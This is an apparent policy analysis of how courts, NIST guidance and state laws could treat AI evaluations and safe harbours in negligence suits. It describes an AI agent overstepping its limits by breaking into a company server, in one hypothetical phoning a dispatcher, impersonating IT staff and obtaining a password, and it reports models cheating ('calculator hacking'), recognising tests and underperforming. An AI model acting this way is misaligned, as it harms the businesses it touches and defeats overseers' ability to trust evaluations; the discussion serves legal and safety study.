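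The simulation did not clearly outperform a much simpler forecast, that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and the researchers' preregistered comparison showed no overall advantage. The simulation did better where behaviour had changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning.

Its worst forecast was for a form of cheating that the researchers call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. At ten million replies a day, that is the difference between 170 and 3,520 daily cases. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including in how tools behaved. If the researchers had reproduced the environment perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

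This matters a great deal for agents, which depend on tools much more than chatbots do. The main forecasts excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding product, and software that other companies build on its models, so they would not have covered an agent like the consultants'. The researchers planned to detect only new misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 0.003% of replies, or one in 33,000. An agent that broke into a server once in 100,000 tasks could go undetected before release and then cause ten break-ins in a million tasks.

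A pre-release result can also become outdated when the product changes. The developer may update the model in July, and a customer may connect it to a company database in August. If the break-in happens in September, the parties will dispute whether a test from May is still relevant. To answer that, researchers would have to repeat a fixed set of tests after many such changes and see which kinds altered the results. If new tools matter a lot and small model updates hardly at all, a standard could require retesting only when tools are added.

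Regular assessments of a whole company are another option. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which looked at agents the companies used internally. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessment much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at the time of its public release. Periodic assessment could also help in court, because the latest assessment would seldom be more than a few months older than the harm.

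### Which of these could NIST publish on now?

NIST can publish a method if a second laboratory could follow it and get about the same result. Where that isn't yet possible, NIST can still tell developers what to report. The table sorts the six questions on that basis.

| Question | What NIST could publish now | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enough elicitation | A method: a minimum set of instructions, tools and budgets, with the score at each budget | Proof that no better set-up exists |
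| From release to use | A method for common misbehaviour in chatbots: forecast, release, count again | Reliable forecasts for agents and rare acts |
| Attackers who adapt | Reporting rules: testers' hours, skill and access, time to the first bypass, time to repair | A result that laboratories can compare |
| Danger thresholds | Reporting rules: the margin of error, the assumed route to harm, the cost of each kind of mistake | A decision about who bears the uncertainty |
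| Test recognition and underperformance | Nothing reliable without more research | A detection method with a known error rate |
| Tendencies | Nothing reliable without more research | A representative set of situations and checked predictions |

The elicitation method would not prove that a model lacks an ability, but a negligence case doesn't require that proof. The jury has to decide whether the developer looked as hard as a careful company would have, and it could compare the developer's effort with a published minimum. Safeguards get only reporting rules for now because two laboratories can use the same amount of computing but can't hire equally inventive attackers to test them.

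An early standard for test recognition and tendencies could do harm. Developers would train their models to pass it, and a pass would then look to a jury like proof of good behaviour. In the meantime, NIST could reasonably ask developers to disclose signs that a model recognised a test, as NAAIMES already recommends, while making clear that the absence of such signs proves little.

NIST's list of the centre's publications does not appear to include a guide to measuring tendencies. This is the most important gap for the freight company, whose case began with an agent that broke in without anyone asking it to.

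## How do courts use voluntary standards and test results?

Suppose the freight company's case goes to trial before NIST has filled any of these gaps. The company's lawyers have NIST's draft guide to benchmarks and its October practices on control incidents, along with some of the developer's own test results. No law required the developer to follow the NIST documents, but a court may still let the jury consider them.

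*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examined 107 reported cases that discuss industry standards. Compliance with a standard was almost never enough for the defendant to win, and non-compliance was rarely enough for the plaintiff. Many disputes were about whether the jury should hear about the standard at all. Because the sample is not comprehensive and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from the researchers' case materials, the survey is a better guide to the arguments lawyers make than to how often those arguments succeed.

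### Custom is evidence of reasonable care

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for two barges that sank in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs had no working radio receivers, which would have brought the crews a storm warning. The owners argued that most tugs did not carry radios. Hand wrote that a "whole calling" may be slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

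Therefore, neither the developer nor the freight company can win just by showing whether other companies used monitors on their agents. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a glass shower door shattered and injured a tenant. New York's highest court let the tenant show that landlords commonly used safety glass, but left the jury to decide whether this landlord had been careless.

Hurwitz and Lu point out that custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects accumulated experience, and AI developers have had little time to gain any. Choi expects courts to hold developers to techniques already in common use, but not to the latest research. NIST's existing guidance consists mostly of recommendations, so to prove common use, the freight company would need a witness who could testify about how many developers follow them.

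### Breaking a law and ignoring advice

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness by itself if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man drove a buggy at night without the legally required lights. New York's highest court treated this as negligence in itself, although it affected the case only if it had contributed to the collision.

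Ignoring NIST's advice does not normally establish negligence per se, because the advice is not law. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime case against a power company, the court treated a private electrical safety code and the company's own standards only as evidence of what reasonable care required. But the company had also failed to comply with a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that failure supported a finding of negligence per se.

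A legislature could give a NIST practice the same force by making it compulsory, but courts more readily treat a law as defining reasonable care if it requires something specific. A rule to stop the agent within 30 seconds would probably qualify, while a rule to stop it "rapidly" might only guide the jury. The broken rule must also be connected to the harm. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that the defendant's lack of a medical licence did not prove that he had treated a patient carelessly. Similarly, a developer that failed to file a compulsory safety report would not necessarily have built a dangerous agent.

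Complying with a standard helps a defendant but doesn't settle the case. Courts commonly describe a safety standard as a minimum, and a company may have to do more if it knows of a danger the standard doesn't address. Some legislatures have given compliance a stronger effect.

Och warns in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs may also present a company's internal AI policies and public statements as the standard it should have met. A family suing OpenAI over a fatal overdose has already made a similar argument. The family alleges that ChatGPT's advice on drug doses was contrary to the safety metrics OpenAI uses to assess its own models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

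Courts do not treat every such promise as a legal duty. The plaintiff usually has to show that someone relied on the promise or that it increased the risk. But a developer that advertises compliance with NIST's practices without running the drills may face a separate claim for misleading its customers. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court let an expert testify that a company had promoted its compliance with safety standards without testing for it.

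### Proving that a safer design existed

Section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is the best-known version of the rule that a plaintiff must show a reasonable alternative design. The Restatement is an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".

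Suppose the freight company argues the developer should have built the $2 million monitor into its agent. The table shows what NIST could contribute to each part of that argument.

| What the company must show | What NIST could supply | What NIST has published |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was foreseeable | Reports of similar break-ins, or tests that revealed the ability | The October practices, which describe control incidents, and reports on some models' hacking abilities |
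| Another design was feasible | A working example | Apparently none for AI agents |
| It would have reduced the risk | Results for the same agent with and without the monitor | A draft guide to running such tests, but no results for monitors |
| It was worth its cost | The monitor's price and how much legitimate work it blocks | Apparently none |
| Leaving it out made the agent not reasonably safe | A recommended pass level | None, so the jury has to decide unaided |

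Few plaintiffs with a $4 million claim could easily afford to have an expert build and test a monitor for them.

Under Section 4 of the *Restatement*, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury can consider this but may still find it defective. NIST's guidance is neither a statute nor a regulation, so ignoring it does not make a product defective under this section.

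Pennsylvania, which *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) describes as an outlier, is stricter about what a jury may hear. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), its Supreme Court barred a scaffold maker from defending its design by showing that it met industry standards. The court reasoned that compliance is evidence about the manufacturer's conduct but doesn't prove any characteristic of the product. A developer there might still be able to present a measurement of how often its agent breaks into servers, because that is a characteristic of the product.

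### Marchant's partial shield and partial sword

Marchant, a law professor who chairs a working group on standards for AI governance, wants courts to give voluntary standards more weight where no regulations exist. Marchant developed the proposal for self-driving cars. It would let a manufacturer use conformity with a safety standard as a "partial shield" and an injured person use non-conformity as a "partial sword." Courts in most states already allow both arguments, but Marchant would also like state legislatures to write them into law.

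The aim is to give companies a reason to adopt the standards. Marchant identifies five main safety standards for self-driving cars. Experts from the manufacturers helped write them, but no manufacturer has publicly committed to following any of them.

The shield would most affect punitive damages, which normally require malice or recklessness. A federal appeals court held in *Drabik v. Stanley-Bostitch* (1993) that compliance with industry standards tends to show that a company did not consciously disregard a danger. But courts have allowed punitive damages against companies that resisted a safer design to save money, or that met the standard but knew of a remaining danger and did not warn about it. A developer whose own tests had shown its agent breaking into servers might fall within the second exception.

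Marchant acknowledges several practical problems, including competing standards, bias towards industry and the difficulty of checking whether a company conformed. One question is whether a company that follows only some of the standards should get a proportionate share of the protection. That would work badly for the October practices, because a developer could follow nine of the ten but have no means of stopping its agent, and those nine might not have protected the freight company. The jury should instead consider whether the missing practice would have prevented the loss.

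Anyone can read NIST's documents for free, which avoids a problem Marchant raises with private standards, which often cost a couple of hundred dollars. But a developer could object that a document written by government scientists is not evidence of industry custom. A Wisconsin appeals court accepted the same objection to a ladder standard in *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), partly because people from outside the industry had sat on the committee. Marchant thinks this was plainly wrong.

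More importantly, a liability shield for developers who follow the open-ended AI Risk Management Framework would also protect careless ones. Marchant's proposal would work much better if the shield depended on a test that a developer could fail.

### Have courts used NIST's framework to define reasonable care?

Fryc writes that courts are already using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define the standard of care, but the rulings cited in support do not show this. For negligence, Fryc relies on a 2000 decision about a school playground and a 2012 decision about a walkway on a cruise ship. Both support the general rule that voluntary standards are admissible, but they predate the framework, which NIST published in 2023. Fryc also cites the Character.AI litigation as an example of plaintiffs treating AI as a product. Later in the same post, Fryc claims only that courts "can" use such frameworks.

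No published ruling appears to have used the framework to define reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) also describe this as something courts will probably do in the future. Some courts may have discussed the framework in unpublished orders, and lawyers may already be citing it in settlement talks. Judges who want to admit it have plenty of precedent from other industries, but a developer that expects the framework to protect it in court is relying on a prediction about what judges will do.

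### How a NIST document reaches the jury

If the two companies are based in different states, the freight company can probably bring its $4 million claim in federal court. That court would apply state law on negligence but federal rules on evidence.

Most technical standards reach a jury through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert has to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether others can test the method, whether it has a known error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists accept it. An expert who followed NIST's draft on benchmarks would have good answers to most of these questions, because the draft covers the test's settings,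 records and margin of error.

An expert who cites a standard has to apply it. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), a federal court excluded an opinion on warnings because the expert had mentioned a safety standard without applying it. Courts often admit testimony from experts who cite no standard, and the other side can then attack it in front of the jury. If no standard fits the product, a court may let an expert use a similar one, as in *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021). That could help in AI cases, where an expert might have to adapt a method from ordinary computer security.

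**Hearsay.** The other side can also object that a NIST document is hearsay, because its writers are not in court to answer questions. Most states once excluded safety codes for this reason, according to a legal guide that Marchant cites. Two exceptions in Rule 803 could now help overcome the objection.

The hearsay exception for public records covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the exception can also cover conclusions based on those facts. NIST's hijacking results for DeepSeek's models fit the exception fairly well, but its advice to hold drills fits badly because it is not a factual finding. Courts may also exclude drafts. In *Smith v. Isuzu Motors* (1998), a federal appeals court excluded memos by staff at the road safety agency because they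 did not represent the agency's own findings. A court could exclude NIST's unfinished guidelines on misuse for the same reason.

The learned-treatise exception is more useful for advice. A lawyer can read a passage to the jury if the publication is shown to be a reliable authority and an expert either relies on the passage or is questioned about it. The jury does not receive the document as an exhibit.

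The freight company needs neither exception if it uses the document only to show that the developer had received a warning. The hearsay rule applies only when a party offers a statement to prove that it is true, and a warning gives notice even if it turns out to be wrong.

**Relevance and unfair prejudice.** A judge can exclude a relevant document if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors might mistake a document for law because it carries a federal agency's name. The document must also address the kind of party being sued. In *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005), a court excluded workplace safety rules from a case against a manufacturer because the rules were for employers. If the freight company sued the consultants, the consultants could similarly object to any practice that NIST wrote for organisations that train agents.

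**Guidance issued after the event.** Suppose the developer released its agent in June 2026 and the break-in happened in August. The practices issued in October came too late for the developer to follow, and they don't prove what developers knew in June. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's Supreme Court held that an engineering standard from 1975 could not by itself show what the industry widely knew in 1974.

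A later document can still show that a precaution was possible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later stability standard to help show that a safer design was feasible. The freight company could likewise use the October practices as evidence that a developer could have restricted its agent to approved network addresses in June. The company would need an expert to confirm that the technology existed then. NIST could make this easier to prove by stating in each document how long the recommended techniques have been available.

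### What the Character.AI and Tesla cases show

The best-known AI case so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a teenager who died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the main claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) presents the ruling as a sign that liability for AI design is no longer hypothetical. But the parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before any court decided which safeguards a careful company would have used or whether any standard applied. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements like this one to delay useful precedents, although companies may still change their practices to avoid being sued.

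Newer cases are still at a similar stage. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Courts have to resolve arguments like these before a jury hears anything about test methods.

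In April 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. At trial, Tesla wanted to use SAE J3016, an engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, to show that its system required a driver's constant supervision. The plaintiffs tried to exclude the standard, but the judge allowed it, finding no unfair prejudice.

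In August 2025 the jury nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). Three state attorneys general have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (roughly $129 million).

The verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought of the standard, but being allowed to use it wasn't enough to win. This is unsurprising, because SAE J3016 defines terms and doesn't set a level of safety. A NIST document that only defined "AI agent" and "control incident" would probably help a developer just as little.

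Standards have a different use in a class action over Tesla's advertising, where the levels of automation help establish what a buyer would understand by "Full Self-Driving". Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to break up the classes of buyers, arguing that nothing shows they all saw the statement at issue (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). NIST's definitions could similarly help establish what a buyer would understand if a developer advertised an agent as "contained" or "fully monitored".

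### Does testing create evidence against the developer?

A test that finds a danger also proves that the developer knew about it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company could have fixed it cheaply. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer is legally safer if it doesn't run such tests.

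But not testing is risky too. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against makers of asbestos insulation. There was evidence that they had never tested its effects on the workers who installed it, and the court held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product and has a duty to test it. A plaintiff can also accuse the same company of knowing about a danger and of testing too little. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous and that it squeezed months of safety testing into one week.

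A numerical example shows when the fear of creating evidence would change a developer's decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent is dangerous, in which case it will cause $20 million of harm. A test costs $500,000 and reliably reveals the danger, and a $3 million safeguard removes it. Assume that a developer that tests the agent, finds the danger and does nothing has a 95% chance of having to pay $60 million, including punitive damages. The two middle columns show the developer's expected cost when courts are unlikely to hold it liable for harm from an untested agent and when they are likely to.

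| Developer's choice | 15% chance of liability if untested | 60% chance of liability if untested | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $4 million |
| Test, and buy the safeguard if needed | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Test, and ignore the result | $11.9 million | $11.9 million | $4.5 million |

Testing and then ignoring the result is by far the worst choice for the developer. Testing and acting on the result is the best choice once the chance of liability for an untested agent exceeds 27.5%. Below that, the developer saves money by not testing. Developers' fear that testing will create evidence against them is therefore justified mainly when courts don't expect a test, and a published NIST method would make it easier for a plaintiff to show that courts should expect one.

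Real test results are seldom this clear. A developer may get 30 ambiguous warnings and have time to investigate only 10. If one of the other 20 later comes true, a plaintiff's lawyer will show it to the jury. The developer's best protection is a record, written when it made the choice, of why it chose those 10.

**Privilege.** Developers may try to keep test results secret by having their lawyers commission the tests. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A routine test before release would seldom qualify, because the company needs the results to run its business. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had been involved in commissioning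 it. The court found that the bank would have obtained a similar report without a lawsuit.

Some companies have asked courts to recognise a broader privilege for honest self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to apply one to routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have other strong reasons to conduct them, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits. This is persuasive for cruise ships, whose owners have long known what a safety review involves, but less so for AI developers, who can still argue about which tests are routine.

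Sharing results with NIST can make them harder to protect from disclosure. Most federal appeals courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government can no longer withhold it from other parties. Hiding results during a lawsuit is also risky. In another case against Tesla, a family has asked a Florida court to end the case in the family's favour because the company allegedly refused to hand over records of impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

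Rule 407 removes one reason not to fix a problem after an accident. If the developer adds a monitor after the break-in, the freight company can't use the addition to prove negligence or a defective design. It can still use it for other purposes, such as rebutting the developer's claim that no such monitor was feasible.

The rule has two limits that matter for AI. First, it covers only measures taken after the harm in the lawsuit. If the developer had added the monitor to a newer version in July and left the old version on sale, the rule would not keep that fact from a jury considering an August break-in. Second, federal appeals courts have held that an investigation after an accident is not a repair. A jury could therefore see the root-cause analysis that the October practices recommend, even if it could not hear about the resulting repair. Hurwitz and Lu expect frequent disputes of this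 kind because developers update their models often.

### Can a lawsuit use NIST's own test reports?

Congress has kept one kind of NIST report out of lawsuits for damages. NIST investigates why buildings collapse, as it did after the attacks on the World Trade Center. Under section 281a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, no part of a report from such an investigation may be "admitted as evidence or used in any suit or action for damages" that arises from the matters in the report. Victims must rely on other evidence, such as their own engineers' study of the wreckage. The rule keeps NIST out of disputes over blame and may make builders more willing to cooperate.

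Section 281a covers only structural failures. No similar rule appears to cover NIST's AI tests, and section 278h-1, the main legal basis for NIST's AI work, doesn't contain one. A confidentiality agreement between NIST and a developer may limit what NIST publishes, but it does not make a test result inadmissible in someone else's lawsuit. If the freight company obtained an unclassified report showing that NIST's centre had watched the agent break into servers, the company could ask the court to admit the report as a public record. The company might struggle to question the testers, because Commerce Department rules require employees to get permission to testify about their work.

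Congress could extend section 281a to AI tests, which might persuade more developers to let NIST examine their unreleased models. But this would deprive plaintiffs of some of the best independent evidence they could get. Transport accident law offers a compromise. Parties to a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident reports, but the Board's regulations let them use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI would admit NIST's scores and test records but exclude its opinion on whether the developer had been careful enough. It would do little to encourage testing, though, because developers fear a bad score most.

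## Which state laws reward following NIST guidance?

A legislature can give voluntary guidance more weight than it would have as ordinary evidence. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act, for example, gave companies that followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data. This kind of rule is called a safe harbour. State AI laws have borrowed parts of the idea, but the four best-known, in Texas, Colorado, California and New York, give developers no defence against a lawsuit by an injured person.

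### Ohio's data-breach defence

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lets a business use the defence if it has a written cybersecurity programme, follows it, and can show that the programme "reasonably conforms" to one of the listed frameworks. These include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its general catalogue of security controls, as well as several from other bodies. When a framework changes, businesses have a year to adopt the final revision.

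The defence covers only tort claims that poor security led to a breach of personal information. Suppose hackers steal the freight company's price files and its drivers' Social Security numbers. The company could use the defence if the drivers sued for negligence, but not if a business customer sued over its leaked prices, because those prices are not personal information. It also could not use the defence against anyone who sued for breach of contract.

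The business also has to prove that it qualifies. The *Client Alert* from Vorys, an American law firm, warns that this may be difficult because NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process. The right scale for a programme depends on the size and resources of the business, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools. A court would consider much the same things in an ordinary negligence case, so the defence narrows the dispute but doesn't remove it.

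Other states have copied the law with changes. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021 and Iowa in 2023. Utah's does not protect a business that knew of a threat and failed to act on it within a reasonable time. Connecticut in 2021 and Texas in 2025 protected complying businesses only from punitive damages, so a victim can still recover the full loss. The Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

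Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Ohio's law led more businesses to adopt a framework or reduced breaches, and there seem to be few if any reported rulings on the defence. Counting breaches could mislead, because a business with better security may also detect breaches it would once have missed. Eight years on, supporters of similar laws for AI still can't cite Ohio's law as proof that the approach works.

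### NIST guidance in four state AI laws

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Role of NIST guidance | Effect on a private lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Part of a defence against the attorney general | No defence |
| Colorado SB 26-189, which replaced the state's AI Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | None | No defence |
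| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A disclosure item | No defence, but the disclosures may be evidence |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | A disclosure item | No defence, but the disclosures may be evidence |

The Texas statute protects a company that discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, which counts only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A company that discovers the violation through adversarial testing doesn't need to follow NIST's guidance. Fryc describes the law more broadly, as giving an affirmative defence to companies that comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

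Only the Texas attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, so the defence does not apply to anyone else's lawsuit. The defence would also seldom matter in a case like the freight company's, because the Act mainly forbids deliberate wrongs, such as designing a system to encourage suicide or crime. The developer in that case never intended its agent to break into a server.

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, gave NIST's framework a much larger role. Companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, had to take reasonable care. They could show that they had done so by having a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The Act also made the programme compulsory and gave companies that followed the framework a defence against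 enforcement by the attorney general.

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that removes the duty of care, the compulsory programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The new law mostly requires disclosures and records when automated tools influence important decisions. Following NIST's framework therefore gives a company no special protection in Colorado. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

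*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law's start, but on 20 November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the date as 1 January. The state's detailed rules were in draft in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" but has not defined them and is not bound by the promise.

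California's SB 53 requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. SB 53 does not name NIST or require a developer to adopt any particular NIST document. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe how they "handle" such standards, according to Fryc. AI Law Tracker, a website that follows state legislation, lists the act as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

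Neither law lets the freight company sue for a violation, but both could help it prove negligence. If the developer states in its published framework that it follows NIST's October practices on control incidents, but its records show that it never ran the drills, the freight company could show the jury both. Plaintiffs have used companies' public statements this way before, and SB 53 now requires every large developer to publish such a statement.

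A narrower Montana law requires companies that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that considers outside standards.

A defence against an attorney general does not bar a tort suit, because the injured person's claim comes from the common law rather than the statute. If Texas sued the developer and lost because of the defence, the freight company could still sue for negligence. The developer could tell the jury about its compliance, but only as ordinary evidence. To give the developer more protection, a legislature would have to mention private claims explicitly, as Ohio did for data breaches.

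Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would reward developers for following NIST guidance. Fryc explains that the bills would protect developers from product liability suits if they test and audit their systems in line with industry best practices. A developer would also have to send the state attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and test results.

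### Four ways to protect a company that follows guidance

A legislature that wants to protect such companies can choose among several designs, which differ most when the guidance has missed something. Suppose NIST publishes a detailed standard for preventing AI agents from exploiting flaws in software, and the developer follows all of it. The agent instead gets into the freight company's server by phoning a dispatcher, pretending to be from the IT department and asking for a password. NIST's standard does not cover phone calls, but a filter on the agent's calls would have prevented the $4 million loss.

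The table shows who would probably win under each design. In the last column, the developer's own tests had shown the agent using this trick twice, and the developer had done nothing about it.

| Design | How it works | The developer had no warning | The developer's tests had shown the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The jury gives the developer's compliance as much weight as it likes | Developer | Freight company |
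| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer was careful until the freight company proves otherwise | Developer | Depends on how much proof the law requires |
| Affirmative defence | The developer defeats the claim by proving that it followed the standard | Developer | Developer, unless the law excludes known dangers |
| Immunity | The court dismisses the claim without asking whether the developer was careful | Developer | Developer |

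If the developer had no warning of the danger, it would probably win under any of these designs, because a jury is unlikely to blame it for something that neither it nor NIST had foreseen. A safe harbour would mainly save it the cost and risk of a trial. The choice of design matters much more when a developer knew of a danger that the standard didn't cover.

Two bills show how much presumptions can vary. Under both, the protection would depend on approval by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the state authorises to check AI systems. Under a 2025 version of California's SB 813, a plaintiff could have overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence against it. The two test records would probably have been enough, and the jury would then have decided the case in the usual way.

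Ohio's House Bill 628 would require much more of the plaintiff, who would need clear and convincing evidence of both misconduct and causation (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). Ordinary carelessness would not count as misconduct, but hiding a newly discovered risk from the verification organisation would, if the organisation required developers to report such risks.

But the Ohio presumption applies only if the injury arose from a risk that the organisation was licensed to check and did check. This is a sensible answer to missed risks, because a developer would get no protection from a check that never covered the danger. The parties would still argue about how broadly to describe the risk. A licence covering "software attacks" would probably exclude the phone call. If the licence instead covered "unauthorised access to computers", it would include the call, and the freight company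 would have to overcome the presumption even though nobody had tested for deception.

An affirmative defence can have limits. Ohio's data-breach law requires a programme designed to protect against "any anticipated threats or hazards", so a business that anticipated a threat and ignored it might lose the defence. Utah's law states this limit more clearly, with an exception for known threats. Without such a limit, a defence for AI developers would protect a developer that saw its agent ask for passwords and did nothing.

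An affirmative defence can amount to almost complete immunity in practice. Under SB 813 as it stood in March 2025, a certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls this "near total immunity". Its example is a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

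### Would a safe harbour make AI safer?

Supporters of safe harbours argue first that companies need certainty, and that a safe harbour lets a developer work out in advance which precautions will protect it in court. It also gives more developers a reason to adopt the standard, including those that expect to escape liability anyway but would pay to avoid a trial.

A safe harbour could also encourage developers to keep records they might otherwise not create for fear of helping plaintiffs. Under Ohio's data-breach law, for example, a business can't use the defence without a written programme.

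The California committee replies that protection from lawsuits leads developers to do no more than the minimum standard requires. Once certified, a developer has little financial reason to look for new dangers, and the committee expects a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Companies that use a certified product might even avoid examining it, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose.

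The filter on the agent's calls shows how the ceiling works. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year and the trick has a 10% yearly chance of causing the $4 million loss. The filter averts $400,000 of expected harm a year, so leaving it out is negligent. But buying it saves the developer money only if the developer would have more than a 50% chance of having to pay for the loss if it occurred. If compliance is only evidence and a plaintiff with the test records has an 80% chance of winning, the developer buys the filter, but not if a presumption lowers that chance to 40%. Under immunity, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

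The benefit of wider adoption could still outweigh this loss. Suppose there are 100 developers like this one, and each would avert $5 million of expected harm a year by adopting a NIST standard that costs $2 million. A safe harbour raises the number of adopters from 60 to 90, and the 30 extra adopters produce a net gain of $90 million a year. If all 90 then give up their filters, the public loses a net $200,000 for each of them, or $18 million. This is much less than the gain, so the safe harbour is worthwhile.

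If the standard is weak and averts only $2.2 million of harm per developer, the 30 extra adopters produce a net gain of only $6 million, and the safe harbour does more harm than good. The same is true of the strong standard if fewer than five extra developers adopt it. Nobody knows how many would, which makes the lack of research on Ohio's law frustrating.

Safe harbours would also give companies more reason to influence the wording of NIST's guidance, since following it could defeat, for example, a $4 million claim. People whom an AI agent will harm in three years don't yet know that they will be harmed, so they are unlikely to send comments. NIST's AI centre would be especially exposed to pressure from companies because it is small and one of its main jobs is to help them.

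Outdated guidance is another problem. Ohio's one-year deadline makes businesses keep up with revisions, but it doesn't help if NIST fails to revise its guidance. A safe harbour tied to NIST's incident response guide, for example, could have protected companies that used 13-year-old methods. A legislature could avoid this by making the protection expire on a fixed date unless NIST renews the document.

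The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, make a simpler objection in the Senate committee's analysis. They argue that a company that followed a good standard can already tell the jury so, and that injured people should not lose their rights because a standard is inadequate. This argument is persuasive against immunity and broad affirmative defences, but less so against a narrow presumption, because a good standard may not help a company much if every jury is free to ignore it.

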